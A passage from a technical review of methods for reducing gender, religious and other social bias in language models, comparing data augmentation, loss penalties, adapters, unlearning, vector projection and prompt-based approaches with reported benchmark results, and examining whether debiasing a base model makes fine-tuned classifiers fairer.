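They also tested three tasks, each with a bias score that is ideally zero. For coreference, the score is the correlation between how readily the system links "she" to a profession and the share of women in that profession. The second task is rating how similar two sentences are. An unbiased model should rate "A nurse is walking" as equally similar to "A man is walking" and "A woman is walking", so the score is the correlation between the gap in those ratings and the share of women in each job. For predicting occupations in BiasInBios, the score is how steeply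 the gap in true positive rate between men and women rises with the occupation's gender imbalance.

| Bias in BERT Large | Original | More dropout | Augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| DisCo, gendered nouns | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| DisCo, names | 3.4 | 0.7 | 3.1 |
| Coreference | 0.37 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Sentence similarity | 0.56 | 0.43 | 0.06 |
| Biographies | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.32 |

Augmentation almost eliminated the bias in sentence similarity, though the result varied a lot between runs (a standard deviation of 0.21). Accuracy fell by at most one point on any task. The score for names, which weren't on the list, barely changed, much as InstructGPT's retraining had missed typical Muslim names. Dropout reduced the bias for names much more. But dropout doesn't target gender specifically, and it seems to have weakened useful associations too, since coreference accuracy fell from 0.93 to 0.88.

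Neither method helped on the biographies, the only bias test that uses real text. Webster and colleagues caution that the dataset has noisy labels. They also note that a model with no concept of gender would score zero on the other tests by definition, whereas equal accuracy on biographies may require knowing that people describe men and women differently. The coreference system kept BERT's weights frozen and trained only a small network on top, so fine-tuning could have restored the bias in only two of the tests. In those two, augmentation did very well on the artificial sentences and slightly worse than no debiasing on the biographies.

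In ALBERT, a compact relative of BERT whose public version uses no dropout, both methods reduced bias in coreference and sentence similarity, but again not in the biographies task. However, the DisCo score for names rose from 3.1 to 3.9 with dropout and to 3.7 with augmentation, so a developer relying on this intrinsic test would have rejected both methods.

Webster and colleagues then tested whether augmentation also reduces bias for names that aren't on the swap list. They swapped only names beginning with A to M and tested the model on names beginning with N to Z. Replacing each listed name with one of random gender lowered the DisCo score from 2.5 to 2.0 for unlisted names and from 3.9 to 1.2 for listed ones. Some of the benefit therefore generalises, but most of it is limited to the listed names.

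During fine-tuning on sentence similarity, bias rose as the models learned the task but stayed lower in the debiased models than in the public one. The dataset has only 5,749 training examples, so this was a fairly easy test of whether the debiasing lasts.

Independent results were weaker. In *An Empirical Survey of the Effectiveness of Debiasing Techniques*, Meade, Poole-Dayan and Reddy (2021) continued training existing models, which takes less computation than training from scratch. Augmentation changed the StereoSet gender score, for which 50 is ideal, from 60.3 to 59.6 in BERT and from 62.7 to 64.0 in GPT-2. Extra dropout made both models' scores slightly worse. For religion, augmentation lowered BERT's StereoSet score from 59.7 to 58.4 and left GPT-2's about the same. GPT-2's religion score on CrowS-Pairs fell from 62.9 to 51.4, but that test has only 105 religious sentence pairs, so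 the whole change comes from 12 of them. GPT-2 also got worse at predicting ordinary text, with perplexity (a measure of prediction error) rising from 30.2 to 35.3.

Researchers still use plain word swapping, for example in *Exploring and Mitigating Gender Bias in Encoder-Based Transformer Models* (2025). Parihar, Parde and colleagues (*Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models*, 2026) attribute its side effects to the swapped copies being too simple and too unlike pre-training text. They use a larger model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to rewrite each swapped sentence with more context, then discard the rewrites that are most ambiguous to the model being debiased. In five models from BERT to Llama-3.2-1B, they report less bias than with plain swapping and no loss of language modelling ability, though they too tested only gender bias.

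### Adding a penalty for gendered vectors

Training works by reducing a loss, a number that measures the model's error. A developer can add a term to the loss that grows with the model's bias. Context-debias, a method by Kaneko and Bollegala (2021), in *Debiasing Pre-trained Contextualised Embeddings*, penalises any overlap between the vectors of occupations and those of gendered words:

L_bias = sum over t, x and a of (v(a) · E(t, x))²

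Here t is a word that ought to be neutral, such as "nurse", and E(t, x) is its vector in sentence x. For a gendered word a, such as "she", v(a) is the average of its vectors over many sentences. If v(she) were (1, 0) and the vector for "nurse" were (0.6, 0.8), their dot product would be 0.6 and the penalty would be its square, 0.36. Training would push the vector for "nurse" towards (0, 1), which is at right angles to v(she) and has a penalty of zero.

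On its own, this term could be satisfied by vectors that carry no information at all. A second term therefore penalises changes to the vectors in sentences that contain gendered words:

L_keep = sum over x, w and i of ‖E_i(w, x) − E_i,original(w, x)‖²

where w runs over the words of the sentence and i over the model's layers. The total loss is 0.2 L_bias + 0.8 L_keep. Applying the penalty to individual words in every layer gave the best results overall.

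Kaneko and Bollegala tried this on five encoder models. On one of the SEAT gender tests, the effect size fell from 1.04 to 0.68 in BERT and from 1.21 to 0.51 in RoBERTa. BERT's average score on five language tasks hardly changed, but RoBERTa's dropped from 80.6 to 68.7 and ALBERT's from 79.2 to 67.5. The extra training itself probably caused these drops, because the scores fell even further, to 66.5 for RoBERTa and 66.7 for ALBERT, in a control experiment that assigned the same words to the two roles at random.

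The control also makes the main downstream result less impressive. In natural language inference, a model decides whether one sentence follows from another. "The woman bought a car" implies nothing about whether the physician bought one, so the right answer is "neutral". The average probability BERT assigned to "neutral" rose from 82.3% to 87.8% with Context-debias, but it also rose to 85.8% with the control. The control still paired some occupations with gendered words, so it may have reduced bias by accident.

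### Training a small add-on

Lauscher, Lüken and Glavaš (2021), in *Sustainable Modular Debiasing of Language Models*, wanted to avoid damaging what the model already knows. Their method, ADELE, freezes BERT and inserts a small trainable network, called an adapter, into each of its 12 layers:

Adapter(h, r) = U · g(D · h) + r

The matrix D compresses the layer's vector h from 768 numbers to 48, g applies a simple non-linear function to them, and U expands the result back to 768. The adapter adds this correction to r, the layer's output before a final rescaling step. The adapters add 12 × 2 × 768 × 48 = 884,736 new weights, less than 1% of BERT's 110 million.

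ADELE has no fairness term. The adapters train on two-sided augmented text, with 193 word pairs and BERT's usual loss for hidden words:

L(φ) = − sum over hidden words m of log P(m | rest of the sentence; θ, φ)

ADELE trains only the adapter weights and leaves BERT's own weights unchanged. On sentences linking people to professions, the average log probability bias score fell from 1.33 to 0.39, compared with 1.11 and 1.20 for Webster and colleagues' two released models. The WEAT score, however, went from 0.79 to −0.98, so by that measure ADELE replaced one bias with a slightly larger one in the opposite direction.

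Lauscher and colleagues next fine-tuned the whole debiased model, ADELE, on natural language inference. After 10,000 examples, it was still much fairer than ordinary BERT, but by 25,000 most of the advantage was gone, which they call fairness forgetting. To counter this, they froze both BERT and the debiasing adapters and trained a separate adapter for the task. After training on the full dataset, BERT correctly answered "neutral" on 1% of the bias test items, the fully fine-tuned ADELE on 13%, and the version with a task adapter on 56%. Their accuracy on the task itself was 84.8%, 84.1% and 81.3%, respectively.

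That is a large improvement with a loss of only about three points of accuracy, but the test is not very reliable. Kaneko and Bollegala had measured 96% for ordinary BERT on a test with the same design, and Lauscher and colleagues found that a related score varied widely between training runs. The method also requires the classifier's builder to leave the debiased weights unchanged.

One advantage of adapters is that a developer can train a separate one for each kind of bias. *MAFIA* (2024) trains adapters this way and then fuses them. *PEFTDebias* (2023) also studies debiasing through small sets of added weights. ADELE is available in the Python package *FairLangProc* (2025).

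### Unlearning stereotypes in generative models

BiasUnlearn, by Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning*, targets larger generative models. It trains on StereoSet's matched sentences, pushing down the probability of the stereotyped ones:

L_forget = −(2/β) × mean of log σ(−β log [p_new(y | x) / p_old(y | x)])

where p_old and p_new are the probabilities of continuation y after context x before and after unlearning, σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β is a setting. With β = 1, the loss for one sentence simplifies to 2 log(1 + p_new/p_old). It starts at 1.39 and is down to 0.19 once the stereotype is a tenth as likely as before. Because it flattens out near zero, the pressure fades as the stereotype does. Simply maximising the model's error on stereotypes would keep pushing, and can wreck the model.

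A second term, L_retain, is the usual prediction loss on the anti-stereotyped sentences. A third, L_KL, penalises changes to the model's predictions on unrelated text, which helps to preserve its fluency. The total is

L = 0.4 L_forget + 0.4 L_retain + 0.2 L_KL

The first two terms shift the bias in the same direction and could reverse it. To prevent this, Liu and colleagues mix some anti-stereotyped sentences into the set the model is trained to forget. If the stereotype score for one type of bias falls below 50 during training, they swap the two sets for that type.

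| StereoSet score (ideal: 50) | Before | After | Change in language modelling score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 62.7 | 50.8 | −0.2 |
| GPT-2 Large | 64.3 | 50.6 | −0.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 65.2 | 49.9 | −1.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | 67.7 | 51.7 | −0.4 |

The second term turned out to be essential. Without it, GPT-2 Large's language modelling score after 1,000 steps was 57.7 instead of 93.0.

Scores this close to 50 are less impressive than they look, because Liu and colleagues trained on one part of StereoSet, tested on another and used the score to decide when to stop training. Other tests are more informative. Llama-3-8B's religion score on CrowS-Pairs fell from 74.3 to 52.4, although the team chose a different saved version of the model for that benchmark. In multi-turn conversations with the chat version, the share of biased replies, excluding refusals, fell from 68% to 45% for gender and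 from 58% to 28% for religion.

Liu and colleagues report that augmentation generalised poorly by comparison. It brought Mistral-7B's overall StereoSet score to 47.6, but its religion score on CrowS-Pairs rose from 69.5 to 71.4. However, they trained on StereoSet's anti-stereotyped sentences rather than on general text with swapped words, so the result is better evidence about narrow training data than about swapping. BiasEdit, which edits selected weights directly, lowered stereotype scores but also reduced the language modelling score by 13.6 points for Mistral-7B and 26.1 for Llama-3-8B. The GPT-2 models lost only about three points.

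Liu and colleagues added the weights that BiasUnlearn learned on a base model to the model's chat version, which lowered Llama's stereotype score from 66.0 to 50.8. They infer that models fine-tuned from an unbiased base will also be essentially unbiased. But they added the weights after fine-tuning, while someone building a classifier on a debiased model normally fine-tunes after debiasing. ADELE's advantage faded when the steps were done in that order.

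### Cost, access and the groups covered

All these methods need access to the model's weights, so a customer who can only send prompts to a company's model can't use them. Their other requirements differ considerably.

| Method | Reported cost | Also needs | Groups tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Augmentation from scratch | 36 hours on an 8×16 array of Google TPUs (BERT Large) | Pre-training text, word pairs | Women and men |
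| More dropout | 3.5 hours on the same hardware | General text | Women and men; races and religions in Meade and colleagues' tests |
| Context-debias | One consumer graphics card | About 88,000 sentences, word lists | Women and men |
| ADELE | Two passes over 105 million sentences, training 885,000 weights | General text, word pairs | Women and men |
| BiasUnlearn | A few hundred steps on four A100 data-centre GPUs | About 12,600 labelled stereotype examples | Genders, professions, races, religions |

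Meade and colleagues' less compute-intensive form of augmentation also covered race and religion. Otherwise, most of the work is on gender, and its word lists cover only women and men. Liu and colleagues note that the available bias datasets leave out many countries, ethnicities and religions. A developer worried about how a model handles "I am a Muslim" therefore has much less evidence to go on than one worried about how it handles female surgeons.

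## How do methods that edit vectors, weights or prompts reduce bias?

Retraining takes computing power and text that many developers lack, so researchers have also looked for ways to reduce bias in a model that is already trained. The oldest technique subtracts part of each word's vector. Newer ones change selected weights, switch off parts of the network while it runs, or add an instruction to the prompt.

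### Subtracting a gender direction

With static vectors, subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a result close to "queen". *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016) found that the same arithmetic turned "computer programmer" into "homemaker" in vectors trained on Google News articles.

They took ten pairs of words, such as she/he, mother/father and Mary/John, and subtracted one vector in each pair from the other. The ten differences weren't parallel, partly because some of the words have other uses (people "man" a station), but a single direction accounted for most of the variation among them. They called this the gender direction, g, and scaled it to length 1. A bias subspace is a set of one or more such directions. To remove the gender component from a word's vector w, they computed

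w′ = w − (w · g) g

and scaled the result back to length 1.

Suppose g is (1, 0, 0), where positive values lean towards "she", and "nurse" is (0.6, 0.8, 0). Their dot product is 0.6, so the method subtracts (0.6, 0, 0) from "nurse" and rescales the result, (0, 0.8, 0), to (0, 1, 0). The new vector is at right angles to g and no longer leans towards "she". In the same way, "captain" goes from (−0.6, 0, 0.8) to (0, 0, 1).

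Words like "mother" and "queen" should keep their gender, so the method requires a list of words that are gendered by definition. The researchers compiled 218 such words from dictionary definitions, then trained a classifier to extend the list to 6,449 of the 3 million words and phrases. They treated the rest as neutral.

Their stronger version, hard debiasing, applies the subtraction to every neutral word and then equalises pairs such as grandmother/grandfather. Equalising makes the two vectors identical except along g, where they become equal and opposite. "Babysit" is then exactly as close to "grandmother" as to "grandfather". This can remove useful distinctions, such as the use of "grandfather" as a verb in "to grandfather a regulation".

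Soft debiasing is a compromise. It looks for a matrix T that minimises

‖(TW)ᵀ(TW) − WᵀW‖² + λ‖(TN)ᵀ(TB)‖²

where the columns of W are all the word vectors, those of N are the neutral words, and those of B are the directions in the bias subspace. The first term penalises changes in how similar words are to each other, and the second penalises any gender left in the neutral words. A large λ removes that component completely, as hard debiasing does. Bolukbasi and colleagues used λ = 0.2.

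To test the result, they had a program generate 150 analogies for she/he and asked crowd workers which reflected stereotypes. A majority of the workers saw a stereotype in 19% of the analogies before hard debiasing and in 6% afterwards. Soft debiasing worked less well. Scores on standard tests of vector quality hardly changed with either version.

### From words to sentences

A contextual model has no stored vector for "nurse" that a developer could correct. Liang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Debiasing Sentence Representations*, therefore applied the subtraction to the vector of a whole sentence. Their method, SentDebias, has four steps:

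1. Choose sets of words that differ only in the group they refer to, such as man/woman or church/mosque/synagogue.
2. Find real sentences that contain one of these words, and make copies with the others in its place.
3. Run all the versions through the model, and use principal component analysis to find the k directions, v₁ to v_k, along which the matched sentences differ most.
4. Subtract from every new sentence vector h the part that lies along those directions: h′ = h − Σⱼ (h · vⱼ) vⱼ.

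The sentences came from Wikipedia, Reddit, film reviews, a television comedy and spoken video reviews. This variety helped, though the reduction in bias was still modest. In BERT, the average size of the SEAT effect for gender was 0.354 before debiasing, 0.298 when the researchers estimated the subspace from simple templates, and 0.256 when they used the real sentences.

SentDebias has no equalising step, because nobody could list all the sentences that would need it. For a similar reason, it makes no exception for sentences that are legitimately about gender, so it removes the gender component from "she gave birth to me" as well as from "I am a doctor".

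Fine-tuning changes BERT's vectors, so Liang and colleagues had to estimate the bias subspace again for each fine-tuned version. When SentDebias is used this way, each classifier's builder has to apply it, and the language model's developer can't do it once for everyone. The results on fine-tuned models were also erratic. In a version trained to judge whether a sentence answers a question, SentDebias changed the effect size on one test of science and the arts from −0.09 to 0.72. In a sentiment classifier, it reduced accuracy from 92.7% to 89.1%.

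Steed and colleagues instead applied SentDebias before fine-tuning, using a multiplier to set how much of the projection to subtract. Developers can still use the method in *FairLangProc*, which notes that the bias subspace usually has one dimension.

### Hidden or removed?

The three-dimensional example can also include "receptionist", which starts as (0.6, 0.64, 0.48) and ends up as (0, 0.8, 0.6). Its cosine similarity with "nurse" only falls from 0.87 to 0.8. "Nurse" no longer leans towards "she", but it is still close to another job that people stereotype as female.

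Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, showed that this happens throughout the vocabulary. They took the 500 words that had leaned most towards each gender before debiasing, excluding words gendered by definition. They then sorted the 1,000 words into two clusters by their vectors alone, using k-means, a standard algorithm. The clusters matched the words' original gender leanings 99.9% of the time with the original vectors, and still did so 92.5% of the time with hard-debiased vectors.

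In a second test, Gonen and Goldberg trained a nonlinear classifier on 1,000 words to tell the two kinds apart, then tried it on 4,000 others. Its accuracy was 98.3% before debiasing and 88.9% after. They concluded that hard debiasing mostly hides the bias. A program that sorts CVs, for example, could learn from past hiring decisions to prefer words in the "male" cluster, even if none of them is closer to "he" than to "she".

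Some of the clustering reflects shared topics rather than prejudice. The words that leaned most towards women included "bra" and "breastfeeding", and those that leaned most towards men included "training camp". Such words would probably cluster even in unbiased text. Bolukbasi and colleagues had made a similar point about "mathematician" and "geometry", which both lean male but are similar for good reason. A classifier can use either kind of cluster as a substitute for gender, though, so the cluster's origin hardly matters for classification.

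### Removing what a linear classifier can use

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, responded by letting a classifier find the directions to remove. Their method is called iterative nullspace projection, or INLP. It first trains a linear classifier, which multiplies the numbers in a vector by weights and adds up the results, to predict gender from the vectors. If u is the list of weights, the method replaces each vector x with

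x′ = x − [(u · x) / (u · u)] u

Now u · x′ is zero for every word, so this classifier gives every word the same output. A new classifier may still be able to predict gender from another direction, so the method trains one on the edited vectors, removes its direction too, and repeats until linear classifiers do no better than always guessing the larger group. Ravfogel and colleagues call such vectors linearly guarded.

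Removing learned directions eliminated much more gender information than removing directions based on chosen pairs like he/she. A linear classifier identified a word's original gender leaning 100% of the time before any removal, 80.7% after removing ten chosen directions, and 54.4% after removing ten learned ones. After 35 rounds of removing learned directions, its accuracy fell to 49.3%, and the clusters in Gonen and Goldberg's test were almost unrelated to gender.

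That addresses the clustering test well but the broader objection less completely. A neural network with one hidden layer could still recover the words' gender leanings with 85.0% accuracy. Many professions also kept neighbours that had originally leaned towards the same gender as they had. The correlation between a profession's original bias and the share of its neighbours that had leaned the same way fell only from 0.852 to 0.734.

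Removing dozens of directions may be unnecessary. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) compares INLP with a single projection along the difference between the two groups' average vectors. The single projection hid group membership about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and changed other relationships between words less. INLP did better on WEAT.

Belrose and colleagues worked out the mathematics behind this in *LEACE* (2023). They proved that vectors are linearly guarded exactly when every group has the same average vector. Their method achieves this with the smallest possible change to the vectors, measured by the average squared distance. For two groups, the formula reduces to

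r(x) = x − [δᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ) / (δᵀΣ⁻¹δ)] δ

where μ is the average of all vectors, δ is the difference between the two groups' averages, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how the numbers in the vectors vary together. The fraction estimates how far x lies in the direction of one group, and the formula subtracts that multiple of δ. There is nothing to train, and the method was about a hundred times faster than an earlier one that also came close to perfect erasure.

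The guarantee covers linear classifiers trained with a convex loss, including ordinary logistic regression. None of them can do better than a classifier that ignores the vector and always gives the same answer. The guarantee is exact only for the data used to compute the averages, and it doesn't cover nonlinear classifiers. Suppose each vector is a single number, which is −1 or +1 (equally often) for texts about women and always 0 for texts about men. Both averages are 0, so logistic regression learns nothing, but a network with a hidden layer can compute the distance from zero and separate the groups perfectly.

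| Method | What it removes | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Hard debiasing | One direction, from ten word pairs | Neutral words are equally close to both words in an equalised pair; nothing about classifiers |
| SentDebias | k directions, from matched sentences | Vectors have no component in those directions; nothing about classifiers |
| INLP | One direction per round for two groups | Linear classifiers do no better than guessing the larger group, if it runs for enough rounds |
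| LEACE | One direction for two groups | Equal group averages, so linear classifiers with a convex loss learn nothing about the group |

*Shielded Representations* (2023) extends INLP to nonlinear classifiers by repeating the procedure with neural networks and using their gradients to decide what to remove. However, Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no practical method can hide a concept from every nonlinear classifier without damaging the vectors, unless someone knows in detail how the data were generated.

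### What a new classifier can recover

INLP and LEACE reduced the gap between women and men in how well a classifier predicted their occupations from BiasInBios. In these tests, a linear classifier used vectors from BERT, which was not fine-tuned. After 300 rounds of INLP, the gap, measured as a root mean square over all professions, fell from 0.184 to 0.095, and accuracy fell from 80.9% to 75.2%. With LEACE, the gap fell from 0.198 to 0.084, and accuracy fell by only two points.

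Belrose and colleagues then refitted the occupation classifier on the edited vectors. Accuracy rose from 77.3% to 78.1%, but the gap went back up to 0.158. This erased about two thirds of the improvement, even though BERT hadn't changed and the new layer was linear.

This is consistent with the guarantee, which is about averages over everyone in the data. A true positive rate gap compares women and men within one profession, where their average vectors can still differ. Ravfogel and colleagues had anticipated this problem, so in each round of their fairness experiments they trained the gender classifier on biographies from a single, randomly chosen profession.

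He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, prove that the two goals conflict whenever the group and the task label are associated. Take a toxicity classifier, and suppose that 20% of comments that mention Muslims are toxic, against 10% of other comments. Suppose also that the classifier computes a linear score which averages 0.9 for toxic comments and 0.1 for harmless ones, regardless of whom they mention. The average score is then 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26 for comments that mention Muslims and 0.18 for the rest. In general, the difference between the two averages is

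(share toxic in group 1 − share toxic in group 2) × (average toxic score − average harmless score)

LEACE forces this difference to zero for every linear score. A score can meet this constraint by no longer distinguishing toxic comments from harmless ones. Otherwise, it must differ between comments with the same label depending on whether they mention Muslims, which a fair classifier should avoid.

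The proof applies to any vector, though He and colleagues experimented on images. In photographs of faces, group information remained among examples with the same task label after LEACE in all four models tested. They propose a variant that equalises the averages separately within each label. This variant needs the task labels, so a developer who releases a general model for unknown uses can't apply it in advance.

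Further training weakens the guarantees more. Ravfogel and colleagues avoided this by freezing the rest of the network and retraining only the last layer. If a developer fine-tunes the whole model, the vectors change, and the averages that LEACE made equal may differ again. Even without fine-tuning, additional layers can extract nonlinear traces of the group. Belrose and colleagues suggest making erasure part of training, but they don't know whether the network would then learn to encode the group nonlinearly.

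The LEACE paper shows that the method can work at every layer of a generative model. Erasing parts of speech (noun, verb and so on) from LLaMA-7B more than doubled its prediction error, from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, whereas erasing random directions had no effect. So the model relies heavily on the kind of information LEACE removes. The paper does not try this with gender or religion, which are much narrower concepts.

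### Asking the model to correct itself

Generative models offer an option that leaves both vectors and weights alone. In Self-Debias, which Schick, Udupa and Schütze published in 2021, the model predicts the next word twice. The first time it sees the ordinary text, x. The second time the text has a preface announcing that what follows will be, say, sexist. Words that become more likely after the preface are suspect. For each word w, the method computes

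Δ(w) = p(w | x) − p(w | preface, x)

and, if Δ is negative, multiplies the word's ordinary probability by exp(λΔ). Suppose a word has a probability of 0.10 normally and 0.30 after the preface. With λ = 10 the factor is exp(−2), or about 0.14, so the word's probability falls to 0.014 before the method rescales all the probabilities to add up to 1.

Later methods put instructions in the prompt. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (Chand, Baca and Ferrara, 2025) tested a gender prompt that begins "Please respond without gender stereotypes or bias" and gives examples of unbiased statements. Other methods have the model look for bias in its first answer and then answer again. These methods can be used even when a model is available only through a company's interface, but longer prompts cost more to run, especially in long conversations.

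Meade and colleagues compared Self-Debias with SentDebias, INLP, augmentation and extra dropout. Self-Debias was the most effective overall on StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs. They didn't test it with SEAT, which compares vectors that Self-Debias leaves unchanged. All five methods were less consistent for race and religion than for gender, and lower stereotype scores often came with worse language modelling.

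Meade and colleagues also fine-tuned the debiased models on a standard set of language understanding tasks, leaving out Self-Debias because it only changes word predictions. Accuracy barely fell. This may be because debiasing spared the information that the tasks need, or because fine-tuning restored whatever was missing, possibly including the bias. They didn't measure whether the fine-tuned models treated social groups more equally, so their results can't show which explanation is right.

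### Editing larger generative models

Projection can be applied to generative models with little change. Chand and colleagues run pairs of phrases such as "He is" and "She is" through a model, average the vectors in the last layer, and find the main direction in which the pairs differ. They subtract that direction from the model's internal vectors whenever the model processes text, either in the second-to-last layer or in all of the last five. They tested this on models of up to 7 billion parameters, mainly to see whether reducing one kind of bias makes others worse.

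BiasEdit, which Xu and colleagues introduced in 2025, trains small auxiliary networks to adjust the weights of chosen layers. As Chand and colleagues describe it, one part of the loss pushes the model to give the stereotyped and anti-stereotyped versions of a StereoSet item equal probability. A second part penalises changes in the model's predictions for the item's neutral version. BiasUnlearn lowers the probability of the stereotyped version instead of equalising the two.

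An edit might satisfy both parts of this loss and still make the model assign a higher probability to nonsense than to either meaningful sentence. Suppose a model gives the stereotyped version a probability of 0.03, the anti-stereotyped one 0.01 and the unrelated one 0.005. Lowering the first two to 0.004 and leaving the third alone would remove the preference for the stereotype, but the unrelated sentence would then be the most likely of the three. Something like this could explain the large drops in language modelling scores that Liu and colleagues measured with BiasEdit, although Chand and colleagues cite the original work as finding little effect on other tasks.

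DiffHeads switches off some of a model's attention heads. Each layer has several heads, which each combine information from the surrounding words in a different way. In *Debiasing LLMs by Masking Unfairness-Driving Attention Heads*, Han, Song and colleagues (2025) asked models loaded questions, such as whether men or women are more trustworthy. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave unfair answers 57.9% of the time when asked to answer directly and 22.1% of the time when asked to think step by step, a relative reduction of 62%. In the seven other models they tested, the reduction on single questions was larger, between 75% and 92%. Because the wording of the prompt made such a difference, they suspected that a few heads cause much of the bias.

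To find the heads responsible, Han and colleagues sort a model's answers into fair and unfair ones and give each head h a score:

S_h = average over the answer's words r of max(0, c_hr · v)²

Here c_hr is the vector that head h contributes at word r, and v is an average vector for the first few words of the answer. A high score means the head pushes the model strongly towards the answer it gave. DiffHeads picks out heads that score high for unfair answers but not for fair ones, and sets their output to zero whenever the model runs.

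When the models answered single questions directly, switching off the selected heads reduced the share of unfair answers from 57.9% to 28.5% for Llama and from 31.7% to 10.8% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Switching off random heads instead raised Llama's share to 68.1%, so the choice of heads matters. Llama's accuracy also fell, from 86.3% to 82.1% on mathematics problems and from 58.8% to 52.1% on a test of general knowledge, though Han and colleagues describe the loss as minimal.

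The fairness scores also need some caution because they came from another language model, which was told to count a refusal as fair and a clear choice of one group as unfair. A model that becomes more evasive will therefore score better. Declining to say whether men or women are more trustworthy is sensible, but a toxicity classifier has to label every comment.

Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bi-Directional Bias Attribution*, work at the level of single neurons, the individual numbers inside the network. They first look for words that provoke biased guesses. The model completes sentences such as "The gender of this sensitive person is ...", and the method computes the entropy of its predictions:

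H = − sum over groups d of p(d) log p(d)

If the model gives two genders a probability of 0.5 each, the entropy H is 0.69; if it gives them 0.9 and 0.1, H is 0.33. Words with the lowest entropy make the best triggers. For gender, Llama-3.1's top five adjectives were "gentle", "nurturing", "sensitive", "soft" and "sweet".

Lin and colleagues then look for the neurons behind these lopsided guesses. They raise each neuron in the model's final vector from zero to its normal value in small steps and add up the changes in 1/H, so that the neurons contributing most to the model's certainty score highest. A second version does the reverse, naming the group in the prompt and looking for neurons that make the predicted adjectives or nouns differ between groups. Both versions then fix the highest-scoring neurons at a constant value, without retraining the model or changing the prompt. Lin and colleagues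 report less bias in three large models, with overall performance preserved.

However, low entropy doesn't distinguish stereotypes from facts. For religion, the top adjectives included "extremist" but also "monastic" and "evangelical", which are informative about a person's religion. Fixing neurons that respond to all of these could remove legitimate knowledge, as swapping religious terms in training text can. Gonen and Goldberg's objection is also relevant here. Holding a neuron constant removes one dimension of the final vector, but the remaining neurons may still carry traces of the group that a classifier trained on them could use to identify it.

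## Does reducing bias before fine-tuning make the resulting classifier fairer?

The most direct test of the bias transfer hypothesis is to change the bias in a general model, fine-tune the model as usual, and check whether the classifier's treatment of social groups changes. When Steed and colleagues did this with RoBERTa, their classifiers hardly changed. Other teams using similar models mostly found the same, though researchers agree less about the reasons. A 2025 experiment on larger models suggests that changing the general model's bias does affect the classifier.

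### Four ways of altering the bias

The first task was to predict a person's occupation from an online biography. The dataset, BiasInBios, has more than 400,000 biographies from 28 occupations. Steed and colleagues used a version without pronouns, so the classifier had to rely on subtler clues such as "mother". For each occupation, they divided the true positive rate for people described as "she" by the rate for people described as "he". A ratio of 1 means equal treatment. They measured bias in the general model with the log probability bias score, using several templates for each occupation.

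The second task, which covered 50 identity terms, was to detect toxic comments in Wikipedia data collected by Dixon and colleagues. The study measured bias in the general model by having RoBERTa complete sentences about people from different groups, such as a gay or Muslim person. A second model rated how negative the 20 most likely completions were.

They changed the general model in three ways and the labelled data in a fourth:

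- They replaced all the pre-trained weights with random ones, so the model knew nothing before fine-tuning.
- They added random noise to the model's word vectors.
- They applied SentDebias to the word vectors with multipliers between −50 and 50, where 1 is the standard method and negative values add bias.
- They left the model alone and altered the labelled data. For biographies, they discarded examples with the commoner pronoun in each occupation until the numbers were closer or equal. For comments, they deleted some or all of those that mentioned an identity term.

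### The gaps stayed

SentDebias lowered the pronoun scores as intended, but the classifier still recognised surgeons 1.3 times as often when their biographies had used "he". Across the 28 occupations, the ratios without debiasing had a correlation of 0.96 with those at the strongest setting. The gaps also stayed roughly the same size, which the correlation alone can't show because it would also be high if every gap had halved.

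| Change | Accuracy, occupations | Correlation with original gaps | Accuracy, toxicity | Correlation with original gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | | 94.3% | |
| Uniform noise | 82.1% | 0.67 | 93.1% | 0.91 |
| Gaussian noise | 78.6% | 0.90 | 80.4% | 0.78 |
| No pre-training | 80.4% | 0.93 | 67.4% | 0.64 |
| SentDebias, multiplier 50 | | 0.96 | | |

The most informative result for occupations comes from the classifier trained on the biographies without any pre-training. It was still right 80% of the time, and it favoured "he" and "she" in almost the same occupations as the pre-trained one. The biographies alone must therefore contain enough information to produce the pattern.

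The toxicity results are harder to interpret. Noise and the lack of pre-training both reduced the typical bias modestly, while the largest biases, such as the one against "gay", stayed the same or grew. But the model without pre-training barely worked as a classifier. If toxic comments were as rare as in Dixon and colleagues' test set (9.6%), a program that flagged nothing would have been right about 90% of the time, well above this model's 67.4%. Its gaps are therefore weak evidence of how a working classifier would behave without pre-training. Steed and colleagues also report SentDebias results only for occupations, so their toxicity experiment shows the effect of damaging RoBERTa's word vectors, which isn't quite the same as debiasing them.

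### A formula with its labels reversed

For toxicity, the paper describes its bias measure as the risk that the classifier will wrongly flag harmless mentions of a group. In words, the measure for an identity term is

(share of harmless comments mentioning the term that are flagged) / (share of all harmless comments that are flagged)

In the earlier invented example, the classifier flagged 30% of harmless comments about Muslims and 20% of harmless comments overall, so the ratio for Muslims is 1.5.

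The printed formula instead measures missed abuse, by counting the comments that people labelled *toxic* but the classifier let through. In the same example, the classifier missed 20% of the abuse aimed at Muslims and 25% of abuse overall, a ratio of 0.8. The two versions would lead to opposite conclusions about who is worse off.

The verbal description is almost certainly the right one. A classifier that treats "gay" as a sign of toxicity should miss less abuse containing the word, so the printed ratio should fall as a term's share of toxic mentions rises, but in the paper's results the measure rises. In their conference slides, Steed and colleagues also say a high value means that a site mistakenly censors a term more often than the norm. Nobody outside the team can check the calculation, because the team wasn't allowed to release the code that measured bias.

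### How much do the labelled data explain?

Before any intervention, occupations with a stronger lean in RoBERTa did tend to have larger gaps in the classifier (a correlation of 0.43), and the same was true of identity terms (0.59). Steed and colleagues suspected that the shared culture behind both sets of text was the common cause. They tested this with a regression, which estimates how much each factor matters when the others are held constant:

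log(true positive ratio) = β₀ + β₁ × pronoun score + β₂ × share of "she" biographies + template effect + model effect

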